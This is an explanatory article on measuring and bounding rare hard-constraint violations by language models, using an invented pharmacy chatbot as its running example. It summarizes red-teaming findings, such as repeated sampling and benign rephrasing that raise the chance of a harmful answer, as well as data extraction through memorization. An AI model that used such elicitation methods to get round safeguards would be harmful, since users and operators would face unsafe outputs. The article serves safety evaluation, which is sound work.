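# Rare violations of hard limits by generative models that are right on average: how to measure, bound and budget them

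## What does it mean to be right on average and still break a hard limit?

Companies use large language models, which are programs that write text in reply to a user's question or instruction, as chatbots, coding tools and agents that book flights or issue refunds. Developers usually describe how good a model is with an average, such as the share of test questions it gets right or the mean mark that graders give its replies. A model can earn high marks over thousands of replies and still occasionally produce one that should never have reached anybody, such as one that reveals another customer's home address or recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. For some uses, the operator needs to know about these rare replies more than about the average.

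Suppose an online pharmacy runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and the law caps a certain painkiller at 100 mg a day (the drug and the figure are both invented). The pharmacy tolerates some answers that ramble and a few that get the opening hours wrong. But the chatbot must never state a daily dose above 100 mg, and no number of excellent answers makes up for one that does.

### One prompt, many outputs

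A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Drawing tokens this way is called sampling, and an output is one complete response sampled for one prompt. Suppose a customer asks how much painkiller she can take in a day, and after the words "no more than" the model gives "100" a probability of 0.999 and "200" a probability of 0.001. Nearly everyone who asks will be told the legal figure, but about one in a thousand will be told double that amount.

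Operators can reduce the randomness of a model's output with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Testers like this setting because one run per prompt seems to be enough, but that run can miss outputs that ordinary sampling produces. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) examines whether models recite passages from their training data. In one case greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token passage and then diverged, because the true next token was only the second most likely. With that one token in place, every later token of the passage would have ranked first. The greedy test therefore found no memorization, while ordinary sampling produced the whole passage with a probability of 16.2%, or about once in six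 tries.

Doses vary in the same way. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) gave six free chatbots three antibiotic-dosing cases for patients with failing kidneys in mid-2025. Each investigator gave one chatbot the same prompts three times in fresh browser sessions. The highest daily dose exceeded the lowest by 0 to 1,000%, so in the most extreme case one chatbot recommended eleven times as much drug on one try as on another. These were hard cases, and the chatbots are now more than a year old.

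Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove the variation either. Commercial model services still return different text for the same prompt at that setting, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful requests through four small open models, 20 times each, at various temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests moved at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. At temperature zero the figure was still 5 to 12%, though some of that came from inconsistent labelling rather than the models.

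### The limit and the judge

A hard constraint is a limit that every output must respect, so good outputs cannot make up for a bad one. An output that crosses the limit is a violation. Anthropic's published guidelines for its Claude models use the term for seven things the models should never do, such as giving serious help to someone building a weapon of mass destruction. Under most of the guidelines, the models should weigh costs and benefits, but the hard constraints act as "boundaries or filters on the space of acceptable actions".

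A model can meet a safety limit on average while some of its outputs break it. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives each output a safety cost, where anything above zero is unsafe. If the outputs for two prompts have safety costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, which passes even though the second output is unsafe. The paper calls this "safety compensation", and it can happen whenever developers train a model to meet a safety limit only on average.

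A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, has to decide which outputs count as violations. In the painkiller example, the judge may need to do more than find a number and compare it with 100. If an answer reads "two tablets every four hours", the judge has to know the tablet size and do the arithmetic. *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia* (Healey, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a workable definition of a violation in advice to parents of diabetic children with high blood sugar. An answer failed if it recommended an immediate dose of insulin without an adequate warning about insulin still active from an earlier dose. A language model judged each answer on three narrower questions, and its final verdicts agreed closely with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the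 agreement expected by chance).

### Two probabilities

With a judge in place, the pharmacy can ask about a single prompt or about all its traffic. For one fixed prompt *x*, the prompt-level violation probability *p*(*x*) is the chance that one output sampled for that prompt is a violation. Other names for it are "elicitation probability", which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use, and "query risk", from Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. The violation rate *r* is the share of outputs that are violations, over a stated distribution of prompts. It is the average of *p*(*x*), with each prompt counted as often as users send it:

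*r* = Σ (share of traffic that is prompt *x*) × *p*(*x*)

Suppose 99% of the pharmacy's prompts carry no risk, and the remaining 1% are questions about combining medicines, each with a violation probability of 0.002. Then *r* is 0.01 × 0.002, or 2 in 100,000. If an advertisement doubles the share of questions about combinations, *r* doubles too, even though the model is unchanged. A violation rate therefore means little without a description of the prompts it covers. In the insulin study, the failure rate on plain questions ranged from 34.2% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to 98% for the ChatGPT chat interface. When the question mentioned a recent meal or insulin dose, failures were very rare in all four models tested that way.

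Ordinary tests also rarely detect small values of *p*(*x*). Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five open models with safety training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took one greedy output for each, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when they took 10,000 samples for each. A request with a violation probability of just 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one violation in 10,000 samples, so the 74.0% figure doesn't mean that three quarters of the model's answers were harmful. Still, seeing the model refuse a request in an ordinary test is weak evidence that *p*(*x*) is zero.

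### What calibration promises

A model's confidence might help identify its bad outputs. Developers can ask a model to state the probability that each answer is correct, or train a separate predictor to estimate it, and then check the probabilities against results. A model is calibrated if the two match, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. Real models are not perfectly calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, whose stated confidence averaged 88% while 79% of their answers were correct. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and were underconfident on easy ones. Newer models are noticeably better calibrated. For the pharmacy, we will assume an assistant with perfect calibration.

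A model is calibrated in aggregate when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies over a whole population of outputs. For example, if it gives 1,000 answers, each with a stated 1% chance of error, about 10 are wrong. Suppose 900 of those answers have no risk of error and the other 100 have a 10% risk each. The expected number of errors is still 900 × 0 + 100 × 0.10 = 10, so the stated 1% is correct for the thousand answers together even though it is wrong for each one. A customer who receives one of the 100 risky answers faces ten times the risk that the assistant reports.

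Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) study this gap in *Beyond calibration* as "grouping loss", the spread of true probabilities among cases that share one score. In their example, a calibrated cancer test gives a group of patients a 60% risk, but all the patients in one subgroup have cancer and only 20% of those in another do. A calibration check cannot reveal this spread because the errors in the two subgroups cancel.

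Common measures of accuracy do reflect how risk is spread across answers, but when errors are rare, the spread barely changes the score. Take the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for an error, 0 for none), where lower is better. Assigning all 1,000 pharmacy answers a 1% risk gives an expected score of 0.0099. A forecaster who knew which hundred were dangerous, and assigned those a 10% risk and the rest none, would score 0.0090. Knowing where the danger lies therefore improves the score by only 0.0009, which is easy to overlook on a results page.

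The cancellation occurs in real data. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) examined answers about computer security to which a predictor had assigned 70–80% confidence. Mean confidence was 76.1%, close to the accuracy of 74.7%. They then split the answers by the model's written reasoning. Accuracy was 50.0% where the reasoning included several plausible answers and 90.6% for the rest, though confidence was nearly the same in both groups. They had already calibrated the predictor within each topic, but such adjustments cover only the groups that somebody thought to list. No method can guarantee the right probability for every individual case in general.

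A model's confidence score usually estimates how likely an answer is to be correct, and most wrong answers break no hard limit. Calibration is equally good whether ten errors in a thousand answers are wrong opening times or illegal doses.

### Three numbers that evaluations run together

Suppose the pharmacy is choosing between two assistants and tries both on the same 1,000 prompts, with graders marking each answer from 0 to 100. Assistant A scores 90 on every answer and never states an illegal dose. Assistant B scores 91 on 900 of the prompts, with no risk of an illegal dose. On each of the other 100, it has a 10% chance of stating an illegal dose, which scores 0, and otherwise it scores 90. B's expected total is 900 × 91 + 90 × 90 + 10 × 0 = 90,000, which gives it the same average as A. The extra point on each of the 900 prompts offsets the 90 points lost on each of the ten expected illegal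 doses.

A third assistant, C, could have B's average and B's violation rate with the risk spread evenly over all the prompts.

| Assistant | Average score | Violation rate | Greatest prompt-level violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 1% | 10% |
| C | 90 | 1% | 1% |

A, B and C have the same average score. The violation rate distinguishes A from the other two, but it is the same for B and C, which the pharmacy would want to treat quite differently. If the pharmacy can recognise B's hundred risky prompts, it can eliminate the violations by sending those prompts, a tenth of the traffic, to a human pharmacist. It can't do the same for C, which has no such group of prompts.

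In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents and combined several measures into one reliability score, but deliberately left safety out of it. They argue that violations are a "tail phenomenon", and that an average would obscure an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. They separately report the share of tasks without a violation and how severe the violations were. The newest models had markedly fewer violations in their customer-service test, so the average and the violation rate can improve together, but a better average doesn't guarantee fewer violations.

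Answer quality can also be much lower in the worst case than on average. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 60 clinical cases and computed the expected score of the worst of *k* answers. As *k* rose from one to ten, that score fell by about a third for the steadiest model and by about two thirds for two others.

The greatest prompt-level probability is the hardest of the three numbers to pin down, because it depends on which prompts are in the set. Jones and colleagues define it over a given number of sampled prompts, so adding prompts can raise it but never lower it. Rewording a prompt can also greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance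 of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million, but for one of the rewrites it was 19%. A determined search will often find a prompt like that, but as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out, such a search shows where a model fails, not how probable the failure is under ordinary prompts.

### Which limits are hard

It makes sense to treat a limit as hard only when a judge can decide yes or no whether it was crossed, and when one crossing does damage that later good behaviour cannot undo. Leaks of private data qualify, because a criminal who extracts a credit card number on the sixth attempt can check it elsewhere and gains as much as if it had come on the first. Hayes and colleagues add that a developer might tolerate the same extraction risk for a generic phrase, so the content matters rather than the copying itself. Forbidden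 actions by agents also qualify, such as deleting a production database or changing a booking without checking the customer's identity.

An average is good enough for judging matters of degree, such as tone, length and completeness. The best dose for a patient is also often a range, and experts differ on it, but a legal maximum dose is a hard limit. Some limits seem hard until somebody tries to apply them. In Larsen's tests of Llama-3.1-8B, decisions were unstable for 89% of the copyright-related requests and for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen attributes this to the unclear boundary of harm for copyright. If that is right, an evaluator who counts copyright violations is partly counting disagreements about the rule.

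Calling a limit hard describes how much a violation matters to the operator, but it doesn't change the model's probabilities. The pharmacy's assistant may still give "200" the same one-in-a-thousand chance. The pharmacy therefore needs to know the assistant's violation rate, which is difficult to measure when tests seldom turn up a violation. It also has to decide what to do with each output before a customer sees it. Refusing every request would keep the assistant within the dose limit but make it useless to the pharmacy.

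## Why do well-trained models keep producing some violations?

Developers can train a model until it almost never states an illegal dose, but eliminating the remaining violations is much harder. The difficulty comes partly from how software picks each token, partly from the text the model learns from, and partly from how safety training measures harm.

### What sampling settings can and can't remove

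At each step a language model computes a score for every token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature. An exponential is never zero, so every token has a positive probability (computer rounding aside), and so does every possible text, including every text that states an illegal dose. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) points out that any such model must sometimes produce falsehoods, but that these will be rare if their probability is small. The size of that probability is therefore what matters, and softmax alone doesn't determine it.

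Sampling at temperature *T* divides the model's scores by *T*, which raises the odds of one option against another to the power 1/*T*. In the painkiller example, the odds of "100" against "200" were 999 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 makes them about 998,000 to 1, and a temperature of 2 makes them about 32 to 1. A low temperature helps here because the legal figure is already the more likely one. If, for another medicine, the model gives the illegal figure a probability of 0.6 and the legal one 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of an illegal answer to 69%, and greedy decoding raises it to 100%. With greedy decoding, each prompt either always or never produces a violation, so the violation rate is the share of traffic for which the model's top choices lead to one.

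Truncation gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero. Top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, and top-*p* sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* at 0.99, "100" reaches that threshold alone, so "200" can never come up. But truncation applies to one token at a time, and likely tokens can combine into an illegal dose. Suppose the tablets contain 25 mg. The model recommends one tablet or two with equal probability, then writes "twice a day" with probability 0.8 or "four times a day" with probability 0.2. One tablet four times a day and two tablets twice a day both come to 100 mg. Two tablets four times a day is 200 mg, and one customer in ten will read that advice. Truncation won't prevent it, because each word is likely enough to be kept. Banning the token "200" wouldn't help either, and it would stop the chatbot from recommending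 200 ml of water.

### Facts that appear only once

The sampling settings adjust probabilities that the model has already learned. It learns most of them in pretraining, when developers train it to predict a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which developers then refine in post-training. Kalai and Vempala proved that a base model that predicts text well must hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods, at a certain rate, even if everything in its training text is true.

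The theorem depends on a kind of calibration in which the statements that the model generates with a given probability *z* also have an average probability of *z* in real text. This differs from the aggregate calibration of stated confidence.

Kalai and Vempala also make simplifying assumptions. The training documents are independent draws from a fixed source, and each contains at most one fact. The model writes without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, like what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, so the model can't work out the missing ones from a rule. False statements vastly outnumber true ones, and all statements absent from the training text are about equally likely to be true.

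Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next item will be new as the share of items seen exactly once. About 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would therefore be new to the model. A calibrated model has to give roughly 20% probability to birthdays outside its training text. The text gives no basis for picking the right date over the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. The theorem's lower bound on the hallucination rate is the share of facts seen once, minus the model's miscalibration and some correction terms.

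*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer prompts and may reply "I don't know". It also proves an upper bound close to the lower one. In the birthday example, the paper's formulas imply that any perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least about 18%, and the paper describes an algorithm whose error rate stays below about 20.1%. Each bound holds with probability at least 99%.

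With 364 wrong dates per person, one of the correction terms subtracts about half a percentage point from the bound, so the theorem gives no lower bound when fewer than about 0.5% of the facts appear exactly once. It can explain why a base model gets a fifth of birthdays wrong, but not why a chatbot misstates a dose once in 100,000 answers. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that appear many times or follow a rule, as arithmetic does. This mechanism should therefore not cause errors about a legal cap printed on every packet of painkillers, though it may cause errors about a dose that appears in a single document.

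### Why writing is harder than recognising

Kalai and colleagues derive the birthday bound from a more general result, which links writing valid text to recognising it. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and the other half are errors picked evenly at random. A language model can take this test as a classifier. If there are |*E*| possible errors and |*V*| valid statements, it accepts a statement when it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|. Then:

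error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The term *δ* is the model's miscalibration at that one threshold. Standard pretraining tends to make it small, because if it were large, simply rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and both imply errors in the model's writing. It accepts an error only if the model gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the share of errors it accepts can't exceed the model's chance of writing one of them. When it rejects valid statements, those statements have some total probability in real text, and a calibrated model gives about the same total to all the statements the classifier rejects. Few of the rejected statements are valid, and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so most of that total must fall on errors. The factor of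 2 arises because each half of the test has a weight of one half in the misclassification rate.

For birthdays that never appear in the training text, no classifier can do much better than a coin toss, and the model's answers are nearly always wrong unless it abstains. Other errors come from a weak model and disappear with a better one. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, can't use the "She" in "She lost it and was completely out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". Kalai and colleagues show that such a model must err at least half the time when "She" and "He" are equally common. They also found that DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while DeepSeek's reasoning model spelled the word out and counted correctly.

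### Can a model just say it doesn't know?

These theorems don't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense because its outputs look nothing like the distribution of real text. Post-training can likewise trade some calibration for fewer falsehoods. OpenAI's article on the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, says hallucinations aren't inevitable because models "can abstain when uncertain".

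How often models abstain depends partly on how developers score them. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Their May 2026 *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, repeats the argument. The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. At a target of 90% the penalty is 9 points. If the pharmacy wanted a target of 99.9999%, the penalty would be 999,999 points, and the scheme would work only if the model could distinguish a one-in-a-million risk of error from a one-in-a-thousand risk. Training models to admit ignorance can make them overly conservative and generalise poorly, according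 to Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*.

Giving up calibration doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) proves, under nearly the same assumptions as Kalai and Vempala, that almost any model with a positive innovation rate hallucinates, calibrated or not. The innovation rate is the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training text. If at most one in a million of these unseen statements could be true, then with a probability of at least 99%, at least 99.99% of the new statements that the model produces are false. Without a further assumption, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakened as the training text grew, which left some hope that enough text would cure hallucination, but the new bound doesn't weaken in this way.

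The result relies heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a model that has learned to add, which can write a correct sum that appears nowhere in its training text. Das and Srivastava also ran a small test with simple word-prediction models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of new texts closely tracked the share that judges rejected, but the judges were deciding whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's outputs may reduce hallucination while still letting the model write new things.

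All of these theorems are about false statements, but a hard constraint may have nothing to do with falsehood, and a false statement such as a wrong birthday usually doesn't violate one. A model can violate a constraint by revealing a customer's correct home address, which it memorized after seeing it once. Abstaining when uncertain would reduce illegal doses that come from a lack of knowledge, but it wouldn't stop the model from revealing a memorized address with complete confidence.

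### An error rate of zero with endless errors

Even if developers keep improving a model and its error rate falls towards zero, it may never stop making errors. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, prove that this can happen in an abstract game. An adversary picks a "language", meaning an infinite set of strings, from a known collection and reveals one new string from it at each step. The algorithm must reply with an unseen string from the same language. For some collections, an algorithm can bring the share of wrong replies to zero in the limit, although no algorithm can ever stop making errors.

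The proof uses a tree that forks in two at every node. The root holds one string, and every other node holds one more than its parent. A language consists of all the strings along one endless path down from the root. Once the adversary reveals a string from a node, the algorithm can safely reply with another string from that node until the adversary has shown them all. The algorithm then has to output a string from one of the two branches below, and the adversary can always take the other branch. The adversary can therefore force errors at steps 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, with ever longer gaps between them.

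A model's error rate can tend to zero while its total number of errors grows without limit. For example, if errors occur only at steps that are square numbers (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), there are 10 errors in the first 100 steps, a rate of 10%. There are 1,000 in the first million steps, a rate of 0.1%, and about 31,600 in the first billion, a rate of roughly 0.003%.

The theorem doesn't predict how any real chatbot will behave. It applies only to collections with too many languages to list one after another; for smaller collections, earlier work had shown that an algorithm can eventually stop making errors. The algorithm in the game also keeps learning, while a deployed model with fixed weights does not, so there is no reason to expect the model's error rate on steady traffic to fall.

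### Training against average harm

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and training shifts the language model towards outputs with a high reward. A variant called Safe RLHF adds a cost model that scores harm and gives unsafe outputs a positive cost. Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below zero.

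This constraint allows the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues describe, where outputs with costs of −10 and 5 pass because their average is below zero. The second output's cost could rise to 10 before the constraint had any effect. Making the first output even more cautious would lower the average further without protecting anyone.

Peng and colleagues' method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), counts only the positive part of each cost, max(*C*, 0). The costs in the example become 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5. No term can be negative, so the average is zero only when every output is safe, and changing the −10 to −100 doesn't change the average. During training, RePO uses cost to split each batch into safe and unsafe outputs. It trains on helpfulness alone for the safe ones and adds a penalty for the unsafe ones. The penalty's weight grows as long as unsafe outputs keep appearing.

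Peng and colleagues first compared RePO with training under a constraint on average cost. They used a model whose average cost was already below zero although nearly half its outputs were unsafe. The average constraint made the model no safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe outputs. The researchers then compared the two methods on two small open models. GPT-4 served as a second judge, mostly on different prompts.

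| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe outputs (cost model) | Safe outputs (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Before safety training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

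When Alpaca was trained with Safe RLHF, its average cost was comfortably within the limit, but more than 9% of its outputs exceeded it. RePO cut that to about 4%, and the model's helpfulness score rose. These models are old and weak by current standards, so the percentages are poor evidence about today's products. The comparison between the methods is more informative. Still, 4% is far more than a hard constraint allows, and GPT-4 classified more than a quarter of RePO's outputs as unsafe.

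RePO doesn't reach zero partly because its penalty is finite. In theory the weight can grow without limit, but Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training under control. The effect of a finite penalty is clear from a formula in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which applies the average-cost constraint while the model is writing instead of during training. The best policy under a fixed penalty weight *λ* multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to:

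exp((reward − *λ* × cost) / *β*)

The constant *β* controls how far the model may move from its starting point. With bounded rewards and costs, the factor that multiplies an answer's starting probability is never zero. If an illegal answer starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the penalty puts its score 5*β* below the legal answer's, its new probability is about 1 in 148,000. The same algebra applies to a penalty on the positive part of the cost. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026), which trains a chatbot for emotional support, acknowledges that a small fraction of high-risk cases may still get an unsafe response because its penalties are finite and its training involves some random exploration.

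### Is it a mistake to constrain every output?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, deliberately constrain only the average. They argue that enforcing safety on every output would mean optimising against the worst case, which leads to "brittle max-violation optimization". They report no experiment on this, but the worry is reasonable. If the single worst output determines the training signal, one mistake by the cost model can send training in the wrong direction. They found such a mistake in Safe RLHF's cost model, which rated a refusal to help steal government data as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained words like "dangerous" and "unethical".

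The objection is weaker against RePO, which averages the positive costs instead of targeting the largest one. A mislabelled refusal still moves the model in the wrong direction, but it is only one of many outputs in the average. Pandit and colleagues' own method applies the rectification after taking the average, so safe outputs can still offset unsafe ones. For example, costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, which would incur no penalty with a limit of zero.

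A compromise is to give the worst outputs extra weight. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole spread of costs with that of a reference model and lets developers choose which part of the spread counts most. Weighting only the most costly outputs produced a model with 97% safe outputs, against 93% for Safe RLHF. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, so a developer who compared averages would have picked the model with more unsafe outputs. Two other weightings did worse than Safe RLHF, with 92% and 88% safe outputs.

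*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) keeps the average constraint but checks it more carefully. The method sets aside part of the data before training, trains the model against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost, then uses the reserved data to compute an upper confidence bound on the true average. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns no model. Under its statistical assumptions, the developer can choose the maximum probability of returning a model whose average cost is too high. With that maximum set at 10%, the researchers saw no failures in 30 trials. In a single run at each of five cost limits, the method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. But a model with costs of −10 and 5 could also pass this test, because the test bounds only the average cost.

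### New prompts

Safe RLHF gives no guarantee about a model's average cost on new prompts, let alone about single outputs. Peng and colleagues define a "critically safe" model as one that never produces an unsafe output for any prompt in a given dataset. Even a model that met this definition could fail on a prompt outside the dataset. Training also samples only some of the possible outputs for the prompts inside it.

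Extra weight on the worst outputs doesn't guarantee safety on unfamiliar prompts either. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* also tested its models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests not used in training. GPT-4o-mini compared the version that had scored 97% with Safe RLHF. It judged that version less harmful on 28.6% of the requests and more harmful on 24.9%, with ties on the rest, so most of its earlier advantage had disappeared.

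The high-confidence test's guarantee extends to new prompts if they come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Its designers warn that harmful requests may become more common after release and that users may reword them to avoid detection. Even if the distribution stays the same, the guarantee covers only the average cost, so the pharmacy's chatbot could satisfy it and still tell the next customer to take 200 mg.

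## How many violations does a small rate produce, and what rate can a deployer afford?

Since training rarely brings the violation rate to zero, the pharmacy should expect its chatbot to state an illegal dose now and then. How often this happens depends on the rate and on the volume, the number of outputs the system produces in a stated period. Jones and colleagues point out that developers may test a model on thousands of prompts before it answers billions a day. A rate too low to notice in testing can therefore cause violations every day.

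### The expected count and the chance of at least one

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives a million answers a month, and its violation rate *r* is one in a million. Score each violation as 1 and every other output as 0. The average score per output is *r*, so over *N* outputs:

expected violations = *N* × *r*

The pharmacy should expect 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1 violation a month. This is an average over many months, and any particular month may have none or several. To find the chance of at least one, start with the chance that a single output is fine, which is 1 − *r*. If violations are independent, meaning that one violation makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all *N* outputs are fine is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. Therefore:

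chance of at least one violation = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ

For the pharmacy, the chance of at least one violation in a month is 63%. About 37% of months have no violation, 37% have exactly one, 18% have two and 8% have three or more.

| Expected violations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

When the expected number of violations is far below 1, it nearly equals the chance of at least one violation, so the two are easy to confuse. Angell and colleagues use the same figures, with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million risk. They correctly conclude that the average is one harmful output a day. But the formula beside this gives the chance of at least one, which they approximate as 1 when it is 0.63. With ten million queries, the same approximation would give an impossible probability of 10.

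At the volume of a big general-purpose chatbot, the distinction hardly matters. With a billion queries a day and a violation rate of one in a million, the chatbot would produce about 1,000 violations a day, and a day without any would be practically impossible.

### Uneven risk

Two models with the same violation rate can spread their risk across prompts very differently, as the pharmacy's assistants B and C did. Suppose an "even" model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation on every prompt, while an "uneven" model has a 1 in 10 chance on one prompt in 1,000 and no chance on the rest. Both have a violation rate of 1 in 10,000, so each should produce about 100 violations in a million fresh prompts, with a standard deviation of about 10. A deployer who only counts violations on fresh prompts can't tell the two models apart.

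The difference appears when somebody sends the same prompt 100 times.

| | Even model, any prompt | Uneven model, risky prompt | Uneven model, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation probability per try | 0.01% | 10% | 0 |
| Expected violations in 100 tries | 0.01 | 10 | 0 |
| Chance of at least one in 100 tries | 1% | 99.997% | 0 |

Suppose the month's million outputs come from 10,000 different prompts, drawn at random, with 100 tries each. Each model should still produce about 100 violations. The even model's violations will come from nearly 100 different prompts, while the uneven model's will come from about ten, with around ten violations each. The standard deviation of the monthly total is 10 for the even model and 33 for the uneven one. An attacker would much prefer the uneven model, because after finding one risky prompt they can get a violation on about one try in ten.

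Retries can change which model looks safer. Angell and colleagues found that, with few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B. With more than 1,000 samples per request, the order reversed. After 10,000 samples, Qwen had given at least one harmful answer to 63.9% of requests, about ten percentage points lower than Llama.

For a known list of prompts, Jones and colleagues compute what they call the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one violation when the model answers each prompt once:

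aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the violation probability of prompt *i*. For the same average probability, the aggregate risk is always higher when the probabilities are uneven than when they are equal. If 1,000 prompts each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the aggregate risk is 9.5%. If one prompt has a probability of 1 in 10 and the rest have zero, it is 10%. Jones and colleagues find that much of the risk often comes from the few riskiest prompts, but they note that many small probabilities can add up to a large aggregate risk even when no single prompt looks dangerous.

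### Violations that arrive together

The formula for the expected count holds even if violations are linked, provided that *r* is the true long-run average. The formula for the chance of at least one violation requires them to be independent, but real violations often have a common cause.

A faulty update is one such cause. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot normally never states an illegal dose, but in one month out of 100 a bad update makes it do so in 1 of every 10,000 answers. The long-run rate is still one in a million, or one violation a month on average, but all the violations fall in the bad months, with about 100 in each. The chance of at least one violation in a given month is 1%, compared with 63% if violations were independent. The chance of a whole year without a violation is 89%, compared with about 1 in 160,000. A year without violations is therefore weak evidence that the long-run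 rate is below one in a million.

A popular prompt can have a similar effect. Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording can change a prompt's violation probability by several orders of magnitude. Suppose one wording of a question has a violation probability of one in a million and another has one in 100. If 100,000 people send the first wording, the expected number of violations is 0.1. If the second spreads on social media and the same number of people send it, the expected number is 1,000.

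Common causes also weaken backup safeguards. Suppose the chatbot proposes an illegal dose in 1 of 1,000 answers, and the pharmacy adds a checking program that misses 1 in 1,000 of these. If the two fail independently, one illegal dose gets through per million answers. But suppose a tenth of the illegal doses come from wrong entries in a medicines database that the checker also uses. The checker passes all of those, so about 101 illegal doses get through per million answers, roughly a hundred times as many.

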